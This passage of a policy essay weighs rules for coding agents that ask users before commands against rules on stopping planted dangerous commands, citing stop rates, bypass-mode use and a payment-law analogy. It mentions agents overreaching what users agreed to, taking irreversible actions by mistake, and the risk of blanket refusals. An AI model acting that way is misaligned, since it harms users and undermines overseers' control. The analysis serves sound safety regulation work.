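
| Product | Planted commands stopped | "Ask the user before every command" | "Stop at least 80% of planted dangerous commands" |
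|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts alone | 13.6% | Complies | Fails |
| Auto mode alone | 89.0% | Fails | Complies |
| Both together | 89.6% | Complies | Complies |
| Bypass mode | Presumably close to 0% | Fails | Fails |

The product that stops about one danger in seven meets the rule about prompts but not the rule about results, and the reverse is true of the product that stops nearly nine in ten. The rule about results would also let a vendor remove the user from the process, which may disappoint people who want regulation to keep users attentive. This is hard to object to if the aim is to prevent damage, as long as the test includes the dangers that only a user can recognise.

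Those dangers need a separate test. When Anthropic's reviewer missed real overreach, it had usually misjudged what the user had agreed to. A regulator could recruit people to give the agent vague requests that leave out limits they have in mind, such as not deleting certain branches. A product would pass if it respected those limits. Asking the user would often be the easiest way to do that, so vendors would have a reason to write questions that people can answer.

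The rule would also need a limit on wrongful refusals, since a product could stop every dangerous action by blocking all actions. The tests would have to be secret and change often, or vendors would train their reviewers to recognise them. With 400 planted actions, the margin of error on a result near 90% is about three percentage points, so the tests need not be very large. They might still be too expensive for a small vendor, and an open-source agent may have nobody to submit it for testing.

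A product's test results also depend on which sessions are counted. In June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode. If dangers were spread evenly across sessions and a reviewer stopped 89% of them in all the other sessions, the product would stop only about 67% overall. To reach 80%, the vendor would have to reduce the share of bypass sessions to about 10%. A regulator that tested only the default settings would miss this. Weighting the results by use would give the vendor a reason to find out why people switch the protection off. Sixty prompts a day would then count against a product if they led users to choose bypass mode.

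A gentler approach would be to publish the results and let customers choose. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars, gives extra points for seat-belt reminders that meet its performance criteria, and manufacturers developed better reminders partly to earn those points. Ratings would help employers who choose an agent for their staff, but they would help an employer's clients less, because the clients don't choose the agent.

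European payment law already combines the two kinds of rule. Customers must give two proofs of identity by default, but a bank or payment processor can skip this step for purchases that look safe if its fraud rate is low enough. For card payments, it can do so on purchases of up to €100 if fraud is at most 0.13% of the value paid, and up to €500 if fraud is at most 0.01%. A provider whose rate stays too high for two quarters in a row loses the exemption.

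A similar rule for agents could require confirmation before an irreversible action that affects other people, unless the vendor had shown that its product rarely takes such an action by mistake. The prompt would protect people while the evidence was poor, and vendors would compete to earn the right to remove it. Banks can calculate a fraud rate because customers notice missing money and report it, but nobody keeps a similar count of agents' mistakes, and a deleted file can go unnoticed for months. A regulator would therefore have to rely on planted tests at first, and require vendors to report serious accidents so that it could check whether the tests predicted them.
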